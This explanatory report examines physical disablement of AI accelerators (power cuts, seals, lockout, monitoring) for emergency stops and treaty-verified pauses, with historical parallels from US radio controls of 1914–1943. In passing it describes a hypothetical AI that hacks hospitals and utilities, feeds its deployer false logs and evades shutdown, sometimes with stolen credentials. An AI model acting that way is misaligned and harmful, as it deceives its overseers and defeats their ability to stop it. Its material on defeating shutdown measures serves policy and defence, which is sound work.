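# Physical Disablement of Hardware as a Control on AI Compute

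## What physical disablement means and which hardware it acts on

Physical disablement of AI hardware means making the machines that train and run AI systems unusable by acting on the machines, their power or their connections. People can switch the equipment off, disconnect it from its network, seal it, lock it, remove parts or destroy it. Deleting a model or closing a user's account does not count, because the hardware remains usable. No regime of physical disablement exists for AI chips. The evidence on how one might work comes from engineering, draft agreements that no state has signed, arms control, and the history of radio and telecommunications equipment.

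Suppose two governments agree to halt the training of large AI models, and one of them says its hall of 10,000 AI chips is now idle. The other government has little reason to believe this without proof. A visitor cannot tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and the operator controls the logs. Cutting the power stops the chips from computing anything, but someone can turn it back on after the visitors leave. So for any measure, the doubtful government will want to know exactly what the measure stops, how fast the owner could undo it (the *reversal time*), and who would notice.

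### From the chip to the building

The arithmetic happens in *accelerators*, chips built for the calculations that AI needs. The most familiar are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Analysts measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses.

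A server houses several accelerators, often eight in the H100 generation, along with ordinary processors, storage, network cards and power supplies. Servers sit in racks. Very short, very fast links join the accelerators within a server. In newer designs these links span a whole rack, so that the 72 accelerators of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 can work almost as one large chip. A slower network connects the racks through network cards, cables, switches and optical modules, which are small plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. The links within racks and the network between them together form the *interconnect*. Training a large model depends on the interconnect because the work is split across many accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Running a finished model (*inference*) needs much less traffic between chips.

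Electricity reaches the racks from the grid through transformers and switchgear, and on-site batteries and generators take over when the grid fails. Air or liquid cools the accelerators, which overheat and shut themselves off if the cooling fails. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about a kilowatt each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines "AI hardware" broadly to include chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling.

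Someone who wants the hall out of use can act at any of these levels, and the choice depends partly on how precise the shutdown needs to be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of verification methods, describes both full and partial shutdowns. An operator can disconnect the entire data centre from its primary and backup power supply. Outsiders could then verify the shutdown with little intrusion, using the site's power draw, knowledge of its generators, or possibly thermal images. But this also shuts down every other computer in the building, which is a reason to keep AI chips and ordinary servers apart. The operator can instead unplug only certain chips or servers and leave the rest running. Someone then has to check inside, with cameras or in person, unless the AI chips' power and cooling use is different enough to detect from outside.

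### Grades of disablement

Disablement measures differ most in how long they take to reverse. Whoever controls the room can undo the lightest measures in minutes, such as opening a breaker, pulling a power lead or unplugging a network cable. A large cluster may take longer to return to good working order, but nothing prevents the owner from restoring it.

Other measures can be reversed with effort. Inspectors might remove the switches or accelerators and have someone other than the owner guard them, or a manufacturer might fit a hardware lock that only a key-holder can release. To restore the hardware, the owner has to recover the parts, buy new ones or defeat the lock. How long that takes depends heavily on factors outside the measure, above all whether the owner has spares.

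Destroying a chip is permanent, but the owner's loss of computing capacity lasts only until they can replace it. An owner who can order new chips loses money and some months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country would need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and the supply chain behind them were both gone. That estimate depends largely on the loss of the supply chain.

Sealing does not fit on this scale, which makes it easy to overrate. A seal provides evidence that someone has reconnected a plug, but it barely slows the reconnection.

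### The steps that every scheme shares

When outsiders need to rely on the result, every disablement measure involves the same steps. The owner *declares* what the hardware is, how much of it there is, and where it is. The hardware is *disabled* and then *sealed* so that tampering leaves a trace. Inspectors or instruments *monitor* it between visits, and the other parties *respond* if it comes back into use without permission.

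Each step covers a gap in the one before. Disabling hardware without a declaration doesn't show how many other data halls exist, and a seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it. Monitoring need not rely on the suspect hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes methods that use separate devices, such as power meters and other external sensors, to avoid the security problems of mechanisms inside the chips. These methods can also include tamper-proof enclosures and security cameras. The devices could be added to existing chips, which matters because most of the hardware in question was not designed to be monitored.

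The response step determines what the other steps must achieve. Outsiders have to notice a restart and act on it before the owner can restore the hardware and finish the forbidden job. A measure that can be reversed in minutes can therefore be adequate if the job takes months and monitoring is continuous, but it is of very little use if the job is short and inspections are yearly.

### Three purposes that call for different measures

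In public debate, people use "kill switch" and "shutdown" for at least three different aims, and a measure that serves one may be useless for another.

An *emergency stop* is meant to halt an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The adversary is the system, along with any company that will not or cannot turn it off. Speed matters far more than proving to foreign governments that the shutdown happened. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many of them, so no single switch will stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists possible US responses in order of escalation. Developers first try to detect the problem, then disconnect the system and revoke its credentials, then shut down the model. If that fails,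 the data-centre operator can shut the facility, authorities can compel network carriers to cut it off, and, as a last resort, a utility can cut the grid supply. Each step can fail, because the system may hold credentials that nobody knows about, copies may already run on machines the developer does not control, the operator may be unreachable, or backup generators may keep the data centre running after the grid is cut.

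On this account, physical measures help only in a middle range of cases. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that fine-tunes a licensed model for commercial cyber operations on rented capacity. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives its deployer false logs. In this case, there is identifiable hardware to turn off. Physical measures would not stop a system that can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

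Legislators have mostly targeted AI companies and models rather than the hardware. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after a serious incident. Audits, telemetry or on-site inspection would confirm that the company had complied, but the accelerators could immediately be used for other work. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres themselves in an AI emergency. The American bills are some way from becoming law. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a related bill on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

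In a *long verified pause*, the adversary is instead the hardware's owner. States have agreed to keep the hardware off for months or years, but the party with the strongest motive to turn it back on also controls the building. If that party is a company, its government can inspect and penalize it, but a state has no higher authority over it, and the measure has to withstand an opponent with engineers, money and time. Speed matters less, since a few days' delay in switching off is tolerable if the declaration is honest. The time needed to reverse the disablement and the chance of detecting a reversal matter much more.

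The third aim is *keeping exported chips from unauthorised users*. The opponent is a smuggler, a front company or a foreign state that already has the chips in a place where no inspector can go, so nobody can disconnect them by hand. Destroying the chips before sale would defeat the point of selling them. The remaining options are to control who receives the chips or to build in a hardware lock that stops them working without a valid licence. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on transfer controls, with a presumption that any sale to a country outside the agreement is denied. They doubt that remote mechanisms would work on chips in unknown locations, since an owner could, for example, not install the firmware update.

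Labels in the literature do not always distinguish these aims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists unplugging a data centre under "Emergency chip shutdown", but describes this as a way for an operator to show that its chips are not taking part in a large training run. Such evidence would help verify a pause but is not needed for an emergency stop.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

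Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted the most detailed plan for a long pause. MIRI is a research organisation that wants states to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They write that the political will for their proposal does not exist yet, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In a parallel version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters ask readers to treat their quantities and thresholds as guesses.

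The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

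The draft also limits unobserved hardware, because limits on training do little if anyone can train unobserved. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared facility. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. A single GB200 NVL72 rack exceeds the limit, and so do three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two such servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 prices, are exactly at the limit and don't have to be in a declared facility.

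The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 of them running at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, a run reaches the monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. Small owners could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed, but breaking the ban would be slow.

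By the same arithmetic, a switched-off hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents would, if turned back on, pass the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours, so even a weekly inspection could come too late. Passing the ceiling would not necessarily produce a dangerous system, because the drafters set it below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms. A run a hundred times larger would take the hall almost four months. But the drafters also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why the draft restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware.

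Parties would have 120 days from entry into force to locate these chip sets, gather them in declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while smaller sets might have to move. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, this is the only one that consolidates chips into monitored facilities.

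Article VII requires parties to accept continuous verification of how the chips at declared sites are used. The methods may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms in the chips, and reruns of declared workloads. Under paragraph 3, if the technical body finds that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance against prohibited use, the hardware "must be powered off", and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually verify that it stays off.

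The rule would require even an owner who has committed no violation to switch off their chips if nobody can check what the chips are doing. The shutdown could last for years. The drafters think existing technology for remote monitoring is probably too easy to bypass, so they see the choice for now as between permanent on-site monitoring and keeping chips off until better technology matures. They consider two to five more years the relevant estimate for robust mechanisms in new chips.

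The paragraph also specifies a result without a method. It does not require anyone to seal the equipment or remove parts, and hardware left in its racks with the power off can be turned back on quickly. The control would then depend entirely on the continual checking. Because each member of the Executive Council may veto the technical body's decisions, the text as written appears to let the United States or China, but no other party, block a power-off order for its own data centres.

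Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident. They treat complete shutdown as a reliable last resort once the chips are in controlled facilities, because the operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. They base this on the regime's design rather than a trial, and in a dispute between states, the operator may be the party under suspicion.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by shutting down chip production, destroying existing chips, or both. This would lengthen the time a rule-breaker needs to build a superintelligence, since they would first have to acquire the ability to make chips, which is slow and conspicuous. Scher and colleagues decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of all the permitted uses, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify what the chips do. Paragraph 3 is the draft's fallback for any site where that judgement is wrong.

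## Earlier physical controls on radio and telecommunications equipment

The United States government put privately owned radio equipment out of use several times between 1914 and 1943. Officials sealed sets, took down antennas, stationed officers inside transmitting stations and confiscated equipment from people who disobeyed. They had to find the equipment, disable it, check that it stayed disabled and decide what to do about people who cheated, and a shutdown of AI accelerators would raise the same practical problems. However, radio differs from AI hardware in important ways, and most of the radio owners had no strong reason to resist.

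### Ships' radios in American ports, 1914–1917

The United States stayed neutral when war broke out in Europe in August 1914, but ships of the warring countries kept using its ports. A merchant ship with a working radio could tell a warship offshore which enemy vessels were about to sail, and a neutral state that allowed this was in effect helping one side. According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Neutrality Enforced* (1914), a short cable from New York, by 10 August the authorities had placed an embargo on the radios of all foreign ships in harbour to stop the ships from contacting cruisers thought to be off the coast.

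Howeth (1963) writes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that customs officials sealed the radio apparatus of ships from countries at war, and that in some cases the antennas were also taken down. Anyone on the quay could see that an antenna was down, but inspectors had to board the ship to check a seal in the radio cabin.

Howeth mentions no ship whose crew broke a seal, which may mean that the seals worked or that nobody looked closely. Crews had a good reason to comply, since American officials could act against the ship while it was in port.

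Sealing ships in port did not stop messages between warships at sea and stations on land. The State Department's *File No. 763.72111/179* describes a warning from the commandant of a naval district that an unlicensed amateur station might be receiving such messages. He recommended closing all unlicensed amateur stations, and the Navy did. The department then reasoned that any later message could have reached only licensed or naval stations, where the censorship rules applied, and said it had heard of no such messages since. This reasoning holds only if every unlicensed station had been closed, which the department assumed.

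Neutrality censorship ended in April 1917, when the United States entered the war itself.

### Shore stations under naval censors, 1914–1917

Large stations on land could reach much further than a ship's set, and the government wanted some of them to keep working. President Wilson's order of 5 August 1914 banned radio stations under American jurisdiction from handling unneutral messages. The Wireless Age (1914) printed the order with the Navy's instructions, which said that naval officers would go to nearby stations as censors and that stations could not exchange cipher messages with the radio stations of countries at war, except for messages to or from American officials. Howeth names five stations that received censors, at Sayville, South Wellfleet, Siasconset, Belmar and Miami. Their equipment stayed in working order, but they faced closure if they broke the rules.

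The American Marconi company disputed the Navy's authority from the start. On 2 September, its Siasconset station accepted a message from the British cruiser *Suffolk* requesting supplies at a point off New York, and forwarded it without showing it to the censor. The censor sent a copy to the Navy Department, but only after the message had gone out. The company sued to stop the Navy from interfering with its stations, and the court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. On 24 September, the Navy ordered its censor to close the station to all transmission, and it stayed closed until 16 January 1915. The censor at the station had detected the violation but could not prevent it, and the Navy took three weeks to respond.

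A Marconi station in Honolulu also broke the rules by reporting that the German gunship *Geier* was in port. Japan was at war with Germany, and Japanese warships were said to be heading for Hawaii. *U.S. Orders Closing of Honolulu Marconi Station, 1914* (2014) retells newspaper reports from October 1914 that the government ordered the station to close unless the company could explain itself. The next day's paper reported that the government had withdrawn the order after an apology. Howeth writes that commercial companies committed no further violations after the *Suffolk* message, so either the official record omits this one or the Navy did not count it. Honolulu is not on his list of stations with censors.

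People across the country also reported secret stations built to break the neutrality rules. According to Howeth, investigators followed up every report and found no such stations. This result covers only the places that people reported, so it does not rule out stations elsewhere.

The Navy went much further with two stations that communicated with Germany. Britain had cut Germany's undersea cables early in the war, so Germany depended on radio to do business with the United States. Sayville, on Long Island, exchanged messages with a station at Nauen. Tuckerton, a New Jersey station whose ownership was in dispute, exchanged messages with one at Eilvese. The State Department's *File No. 811.741/19* (1914) shows that Sayville could at first send neutral messages in plain language at the usual rates and cipher messages under certain conditions. The Navy began operating Tuckerton in the autumn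 of 1914 and took over Sayville in July 1915.

The State Department's *File No. 811.741/43 and 46* (1914) contains the rules for Tuckerton. Only American citizens could work there. Anyone sending a cipher message had to give officials the key, and anyone sending a message in a foreign language had to provide an English translation that the censors accepted. Private and commercial messages had to be in plain language and no longer than 25 words. Censors reworded messages when they thought neutrality required it, which could also have destroyed any signal hidden in the choice of words. A censor had to countersign every message before it was transmitted or delivered.

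Under these rules, the station could send only messages that the Navy could read, whether or not anyone suspected the sender. The power-off rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement applies the same principle to AI chips.

Reading every message was feasible because there were few of them. Howeth counts 13,789 paid messages sent from Tuckerton between 27 October 1914 and 30 June 1915, or about 56 a day. At Sayville, the owners kept the accounts and sent the Navy copies of all messages and accounting forms to compare with its own records.

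The arrangement ended when the United States declared war. A U.S. Navy engineering history records that the Navy seized Sayville, Tuckerton and the other private long-distance stations. Bryant (1919), then acting director of the Naval Communication Service, adds in *The United States Naval Communication Service* that the Navy increased the power of Sayville and Tuckerton and used them for its own traffic with Europe. The seizures illustrate the risk that an inspector given full control of equipment will keep it.

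### The closing of amateur stations, 1917–1919

On 6 April 1917, the government moved from supervision to a near-total ban. Under the president's order, reproduced in the State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), the government would operate the radio stations it needed and close the rest. According to Bryant, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations and closed all the amateur ones.

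*War!* (1917), an editorial in the American Radio Relay League's magazine QST, reprints the letter that told amateurs to lower their antennas to the ground, disconnect all their apparatus and make it inoperative in some further way. The order covered receivers as well as transmitters. Each owner had to return a form confirming compliance, and anyone who failed to do so could expect "a rigid investigation". The government therefore relied first on owners' declarations. The editorial put the number of amateurs then lowering their antennas in the tens of thousands, although the league had only a little over 3,000 members.

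Inspectors sealed some of the equipment too. Many transmitters of the time produced a radio signal by building up a high voltage across a small gap until a spark jumped. The Electrical Experimenter's *How the Government Seals Radio Apparatus* (1917) describes how inspectors wrapped heavy wire around the two poles of the gap and joined the ends with wax bearing the great seal of the United States. The wire short-circuited the gap so that no spark could form, and the wax revealed whether anyone had removed the wire, an early example of combining disablement with tamper evidence. An owner could have removed the wire in a few moments, so the seal relied on the threat of a heavy prison sentence for breaking it. This method could not disable receivers, which have no spark gap.

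Local authorities did much of the early work of closing radio stations. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of amateur radio, reports that the sheriff, his deputies and the police in Buffalo, New York, had closed more than 300 stations by mid-April. The city also set up a station in the federal building to listen for any that were still transmitting.

The Navy did the same thing on a national scale from 3 April 1917 until the armistice of 11 November 1918. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) describes the method. Operators listened on wavelengths from 50 to 50,000 metres and learned to recognise the Allies' official stations. When they heard a signal they could not identify, they alerted three direction-finding stations, known as radio compasses, placed in a triangle around the district. Each compass gave the direction of the signal, and the three lines usually crossed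 within a mile of the transmitter. Investigators then drove to the area and looked for suspicious overhead wires. When they found a station, they confiscated all of it and frightened the owner.

Some amateurs made up private call signs or sent meaningless signals to see whether they would be caught. For antennas, they used clotheslines threaded with wire, disused telephone wires, iron fences and chicken netting. Boucheron writes that investigators soon located them and that publicity about these cases helped close the remaining stations fairly quickly.

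Bryant was less positive, telling an audience of engineers in October 1919 that the Navy had found it "exceedingly difficult" to locate people using radio unlawfully. He also said that the Navy had no efficient way to locate German submarines from their signals when they arrived off the coast in June 1918, and that it developed its radio compass system in response. Boucheron may be describing the last months of the war, or the area around New York, where he says investigators arrived especially fast. If so, the government had banned amateur radio for more than a year before it could reliably find violators.

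According to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, amateur radio operators did not regain their operating privileges until November 1919, a year after the armistice.

### Sealing merchant ships, 1939–1943

When war began in Europe in September 1939, the United States was again neutral and resumed sealing ships' radios. The U.S. Navy's *Neutrality Instructions* (1940) include Coast Guard instructions on radio dated 11 September 1939, days after the first neutrality proclamation. The surviving paperwork shows the daily difficulties much more clearly than it does for the earlier period of neutrality.

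Officials had trouble deciding which ships' radios to seal. The first rules covered merchant ships of countries at war, but a country at war could also charter a neutral ship. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Panamanian S.S. (Tanker) Dean Emery; charter of by belligerent nation* (1940) reports such a case at Texas City in March 1940. An amendment that month extended sealing to neutral merchant ships wholly chartered by belligerents. In New York, an intelligence officer thought this included the *Agwistar*, an American ship on charter to a Montreal paper company, and planned to seal its radio unless headquarters objected. Officials could also seal too much. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Sealing of radio apparatus on non-belligerent vessels* (1941), the service's Seattle office passes on an explanation from customs officers in Tacoma, who had sealed a Panamanian ship's radio.

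The New York officer's memo of 6 May (U.S. Coast Guard, 1940) is mainly about ships bound for Albany, which passed through New York harbour on their way up the Hudson, often at night. Most came from another American port, so they did not have to stop for quarantine inspection, and the Coast Guard did not always know they were coming. The sealing staff was small and did not work around the clock. Four or five belligerent ships went to Albany each week, and the officer's men sealed the radios on about half of them in New York at best. They had to drive to Albany to seal the others, which could have used their radios all the way up the river.

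The officer wrote that no harm had been done, but he gave no grounds. He suggested stationing a radioman permanently in Albany, which he thought would be cheaper and less trouble than keeping a crew and boats ready in New York day and night. The problem was that inspectors lacked advance notice of the ships and had too few people to meet them, rather than anything to do with the seals themselves.

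Record-keeping had become more careful by the time officials in Florida completed the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Radio Sealing*, apparently in 1943. The form identifies the ship, its owner, its last port, and the make and frequency range of its transmitter, but has no entry for receivers. The inspector, a junior seaman, seems to have disabled the set by grounding a coil in the antenna circuit. He had to certify the serial numbers of the seals he used, which would let a later inspector check whether a seal was the original one, as a uniform wax stamp would not.

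The seals were needed only to keep a ship's radio silent in American waters, and they came off each time the ship left. If naval officials had not already removed them, the form authorised the master to do so once the ship was outside American jurisdiction, and nobody was meant to check the radio after that. The measure had to be easy to reverse because a crew needs its radio at sea.

### Detecting transmitters, receivers and chips

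The Navy's listening system worked because operators could detect a forbidden transmission from a long distance, without entering the building or knowing that the station existed. They could not detect a receiver this way. Boucheron writes that the only possible clue to a secret receiving station was the chance discovery of its antenna. The Navy sent trained observers, many of them former amateurs who knew the tricks, around the country to look for antennas. They often found that an innocent-looking telephone wire led to an elaborate receiving set.

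Two young electrical engineers in the Bronx hid their antenna better than most. They ran very fine enamelled wire around the tops of two apartment buildings, on small insulated tacks under the cornices, where nobody could see it from the street or the roof. An electrician repairing the doorbells leaned over the railing and happened to touch it. He knew a little about radio, so he followed the wire to a third-floor window and told the authorities. Investigators found a powerful long-distance receiver and a log of signals from France, Germany and Italy. The Navy's listening stations and radio compasses played no part in the discovery. Nobody can know how many similar sets inspectors missed.

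Transmitters can also be hidden to some extent. According to Boucheron, German submarines talked to each other on wavelengths of 60 to 75 metres, well below the commercial ships' minimum of about 500 metres, so nearby ships did not hear them until someone discovered the practice. High-power stations in Germany sent out press reports while a nearby antenna sent cipher messages on the same wavelength. Bryant adds that submarines stopped using their radios soon after the Navy set up compass stations on the coast, and he believed the stations were the reason. If he was right, detection stopped the use of radios that no inspector could have reached to seal.

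An accelerator is closer to a receiver, because it does not broadcast what it is calculating. But it uses electricity and gives off heat, both of which increase with the number of chips. A hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, while the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside declared facilities draw about 16 kilowatts. The hall would be hard to hide from anyone monitoring its power supply, but the small cluster could sit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building, much like the set in the Bronx.

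What inspectors can prove from power and heat readings depends on the rule they are enforcing. If a site may do some kinds of work but not others, the readings are not enough, and inspectors must examine the work itself, as the Tuckerton censors had to read each message. If the site must stay off, any large use of power by its chips is a violation, whatever the purpose. The Navy had a similar advantage after April 1917, when its operators did not have to understand a strange signal because any station they could not identify was suspect. A complete shutdown therefore makes chips at a known site much easier to police, but it does not help inspectors find an undeclared site.

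### Numbers, spare parts and motives

The number of owners largely determined how officials could check on them. The Navy could put an officer in each of a handful of commercial stations, but there were tens of thousands of amateurs, too many to visit, so it had to combine forms, local police, remote listening and publicity. Inspectors could similarly be stationed at a country's largest data centres, but this would not work for small clusters spread across many owners. This is a practical argument for gathering chips into a limited number of declared facilities.

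Radios were also easy to rebuild. An amateur who had lowered his antenna could string up another from household materials, and he still had the rest of the set unless inspectors had confiscated it. Nobody can improvise an accelerator this way, so removing or destroying accelerators is a more lasting measure than confiscating a radio. The difficulty of building a replacement matters much less if the chips are merely switched off.

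A radio violation can also take less time than an AI training violation. A single message can reveal a ship's position, so the few hours that a ship spent on the Hudson with an unsealed radio could have been enough to give its position away. Large training runs usually take longer, which gives inspectors more time to notice them, although a big enough hall could break the draft agreement's ban in little more than a day.

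The least encouraging difference is that most American amateurs who owned stations wanted to help the government. The league's board offered its members as inspectors who could report on every station in their districts and help eliminate secret ones. Boucheron writes that most of the young men in the hobby enlisted in the Army or Navy as soon as the country entered the war. The ships' crews had less reason to be loyal, but they were in American waters. The American Marconi company resisted and lost the use of a station for almost four months.

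In all four cases, the inspectors' own government could enter the premises, take the equipment and punish the owner. The threat of prison makes a wax seal a serious obstacle to a private citizen, but a foreign government would face no such penalty for breaking one in its own data hall. The cases therefore don't show whether sealing or disconnection would work against a state acting on its own territory.

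### Uses beyond the stated purpose

Officials sometimes used these powers more broadly than neutrality or security required. Howeth writes that in 1914 one naval district banned all amateur transmissions long enough to impress on owners that they should keep their messages to a minimum. The San Jose Evening News' *Treason to Possess Wireless Stations* (1917) reports that the city manager announced that keeping a radio station was treason, even if the operators were boys, whereas the Navy's letter to amateurs had threatened an investigation. Boucheron suggests that the two engineers in the Bronx might have been interned if they had been unable to prove their citizenship, loyalty and good character, although he was sure that they meant no harm.

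The ban on receivers is the more troubling precedent. Unlike a transmitter, a receiver could not send information to the enemy. The government had some reason to worry, since spies could copy military messages, but the ban also stopped ordinary people from hearing foreign stations. A government that wanted to control what its population heard could issue almost the same order. Powers to disable computing hardware could be misused in a similar way, for instance to shut down a critic's servers on the pretext that they might be running a forbidden model.

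Inspectors can later use the information they collect against the party they inspected. The 1914 rules for Tuckerton promised that the Navy would treat code books and the contents of all messages as confidential. After the war, the New York Herald (1918) reported that the Navy had studied its file copies of the messages that Sayville and Tuckerton exchanged with Germany before April 1917. Working with the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of seizing enemy property, it used them to confiscate German assets worth millions of dollars. One message led to $10 million worth of ships, and another helped the Navy obtain the Sayville station itself. The Germans had accepted inspection to keep their radio link while the United States was neutral, and the United States used the resulting records against them after it entered the war. A state considering opening its data centres to a rival's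 inspectors would have good reason to worry about the same thing.

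## Cutting the power to a data centre

An accelerator cannot run without electricity, whatever software is on it and whoever controls that software. But engineers design data centres to keep running when the supply fails. Anyone who wants to stop one by cutting its power has to defeat those safeguards or persuade the operator to switch it off, and then keep the power off.

### From the grid connection to the chip

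A large data centre takes high-voltage electricity from the grid. Transformers in a substation, often on site, lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers) divides the power among the halls. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries that takes over instantly if the incoming power fails. The batteries usually last a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. Cables or metal bars carry the current to the racks, where power supplies convert it into the low-voltage direct current that servers use.

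The effect of a cut depends mostly on whether it comes before or after the generators and batteries. In a typical design, the possibilities are these:

| Point of the cut | What stops | How soon | How the owner undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection or substation | Only the grid supply; halls with generators keep computing | When the fuel runs out, often after a day or more | Gets the breaker closed again, or keeps buying fuel |
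| Hall switchgear, between generators and batteries | The whole hall | Within minutes, as the batteries run down | Closes the breaker and restarts the servers in stages |
| Hall switchgear, after the batteries | The whole hall | At once | Closes the breaker and restarts the servers in stages |
| Rack | One rack, with up to 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 | At once | Closes the rack's breaker or plugs it back in |
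| Server | One server, often with eight accelerators | At once | Plugs it back in |

Many data halls also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, which cuts mains and battery power together. It is the closest thing to the red button people mention in public debate, but each one covers a single room, and someone usually has to be there to press it.

Switching a server off through its software is a weaker control than unplugging it, because a small management processor keeps running as long as the server is plugged in. An administrator can use that processor to turn the server back on from another building, and so could an AI system that had stolen the administrator's credentials.

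A power cut also deletes very little. The accelerators lose the contents of their working memory, but the model stays on the storage drives. Training programs save their progress at intervals, in files called checkpoints, and can resume from the last one. According to The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, operators of some of the highest-performing AI facilities have begun to rely on checkpoints instead of backup power for their servers. Cutting the grid supply would stop such a site almost at once, but its owner would be well prepared to resume from a checkpoint.

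Some planned sites would hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports plans to build dedicated power supplies for 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, using gas turbines, generators or fuel cells. In 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, on-site power would be the main supply. A utility could not stop these by opening a breaker, so someone would have to shut down the turbines or close the gas pipeline.

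Shutting down a few turbines might not be enough to stop a data centre, because owners have to plan for breakdowns. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge, gives the example of a site with 41 turbines. If each is down 3 to 5% of the time, one or two will be down on average, not counting planned maintenance. A site with enough spare capacity to keep running through ordinary failures could also keep running through a partial disconnection.

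### What happens when the grid connection fails

Cutting a data centre off from the grid may achieve little if it has backup generators. In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at once. They had all switched to backup generators, according to Quartz (2026), which cites an incident report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. To the grid operator, they appeared to have shut down, so a fall in grid demand is not enough to confirm a shutdown.

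Backup power can also last much longer than a brief fault. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County, in the middle of the same cluster. The data centres that the substation served used backup power for several days, according to the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality, cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

Even a day or two may be too long, since a hall of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 28 hours to break the draft agreement's training ban. Operators commonly store enough diesel for one or two days, so a hall with a two-day supply could lose grid power and still finish the banned run without a fuel delivery. After that, it would need roughly 60,000 litres a day, about two road tankers' worth. Inspectors at the gate could easily spot the tankers and police could stop them, but both would have to be in place before the stored fuel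 ran out.

### Holding the power off

Factories have long had to keep machines off while someone is working inside them. American workplace-safety rules call the standard method *lockout/tagout*. A worker shuts the machine down and, for each source of energy, opens an isolating switch that physically breaks the circuit. They then padlock each switch open and attach a tag with their name and a warning. Next, they release any energy still stored in the machine, for example in a spring or a capacitor. Finally, they try to start the machine to check that they haven't missed a source.

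When several people work on the same machine, each puts their own lock on a shared clasp, and nobody can close the switch until the last lock is off. The rules do not count a push button or a control circuit as isolation, since a fault or a person elsewhere could override it. By the same standard, a server shut down through software is not isolated.

To lock out a data hall, inspectors would need a wiring diagram and time to check it against the building. They would have to find every source of power, including a second grid feed, the generators, the batteries and any cable from a neighbouring hall. They would open and lock a switch for each source, disconnect the batteries, and try to start some of the servers to check that the power was off. Lights, fire alarms and the inspectors' own cameras would need a separate supply. The owner and the inspectors could each put a lock on the same clasp,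 so that neither could properly restore the power without the other.

No one appears to have tried lockout on AI hardware as part of an agreement. The bigger problem is that lockout protects people from mistakes by colleagues who also want them to be safe. An owner who wants the power back can remove a padlock with bolt cutters in under a minute, or leave it in place and run a new cable around the switch. Supplying all 10 megawatts from generators would take several truck-sized units, but a small portable one could run 16 H100-equivalents. The lock makes an accidental restart unlikely and a deliberate one harder to excuse, but it adds almost nothing to the time needed to reverse the shutdown, so it still needs seals and continual monitoring.

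### Who could lawfully order a power cut

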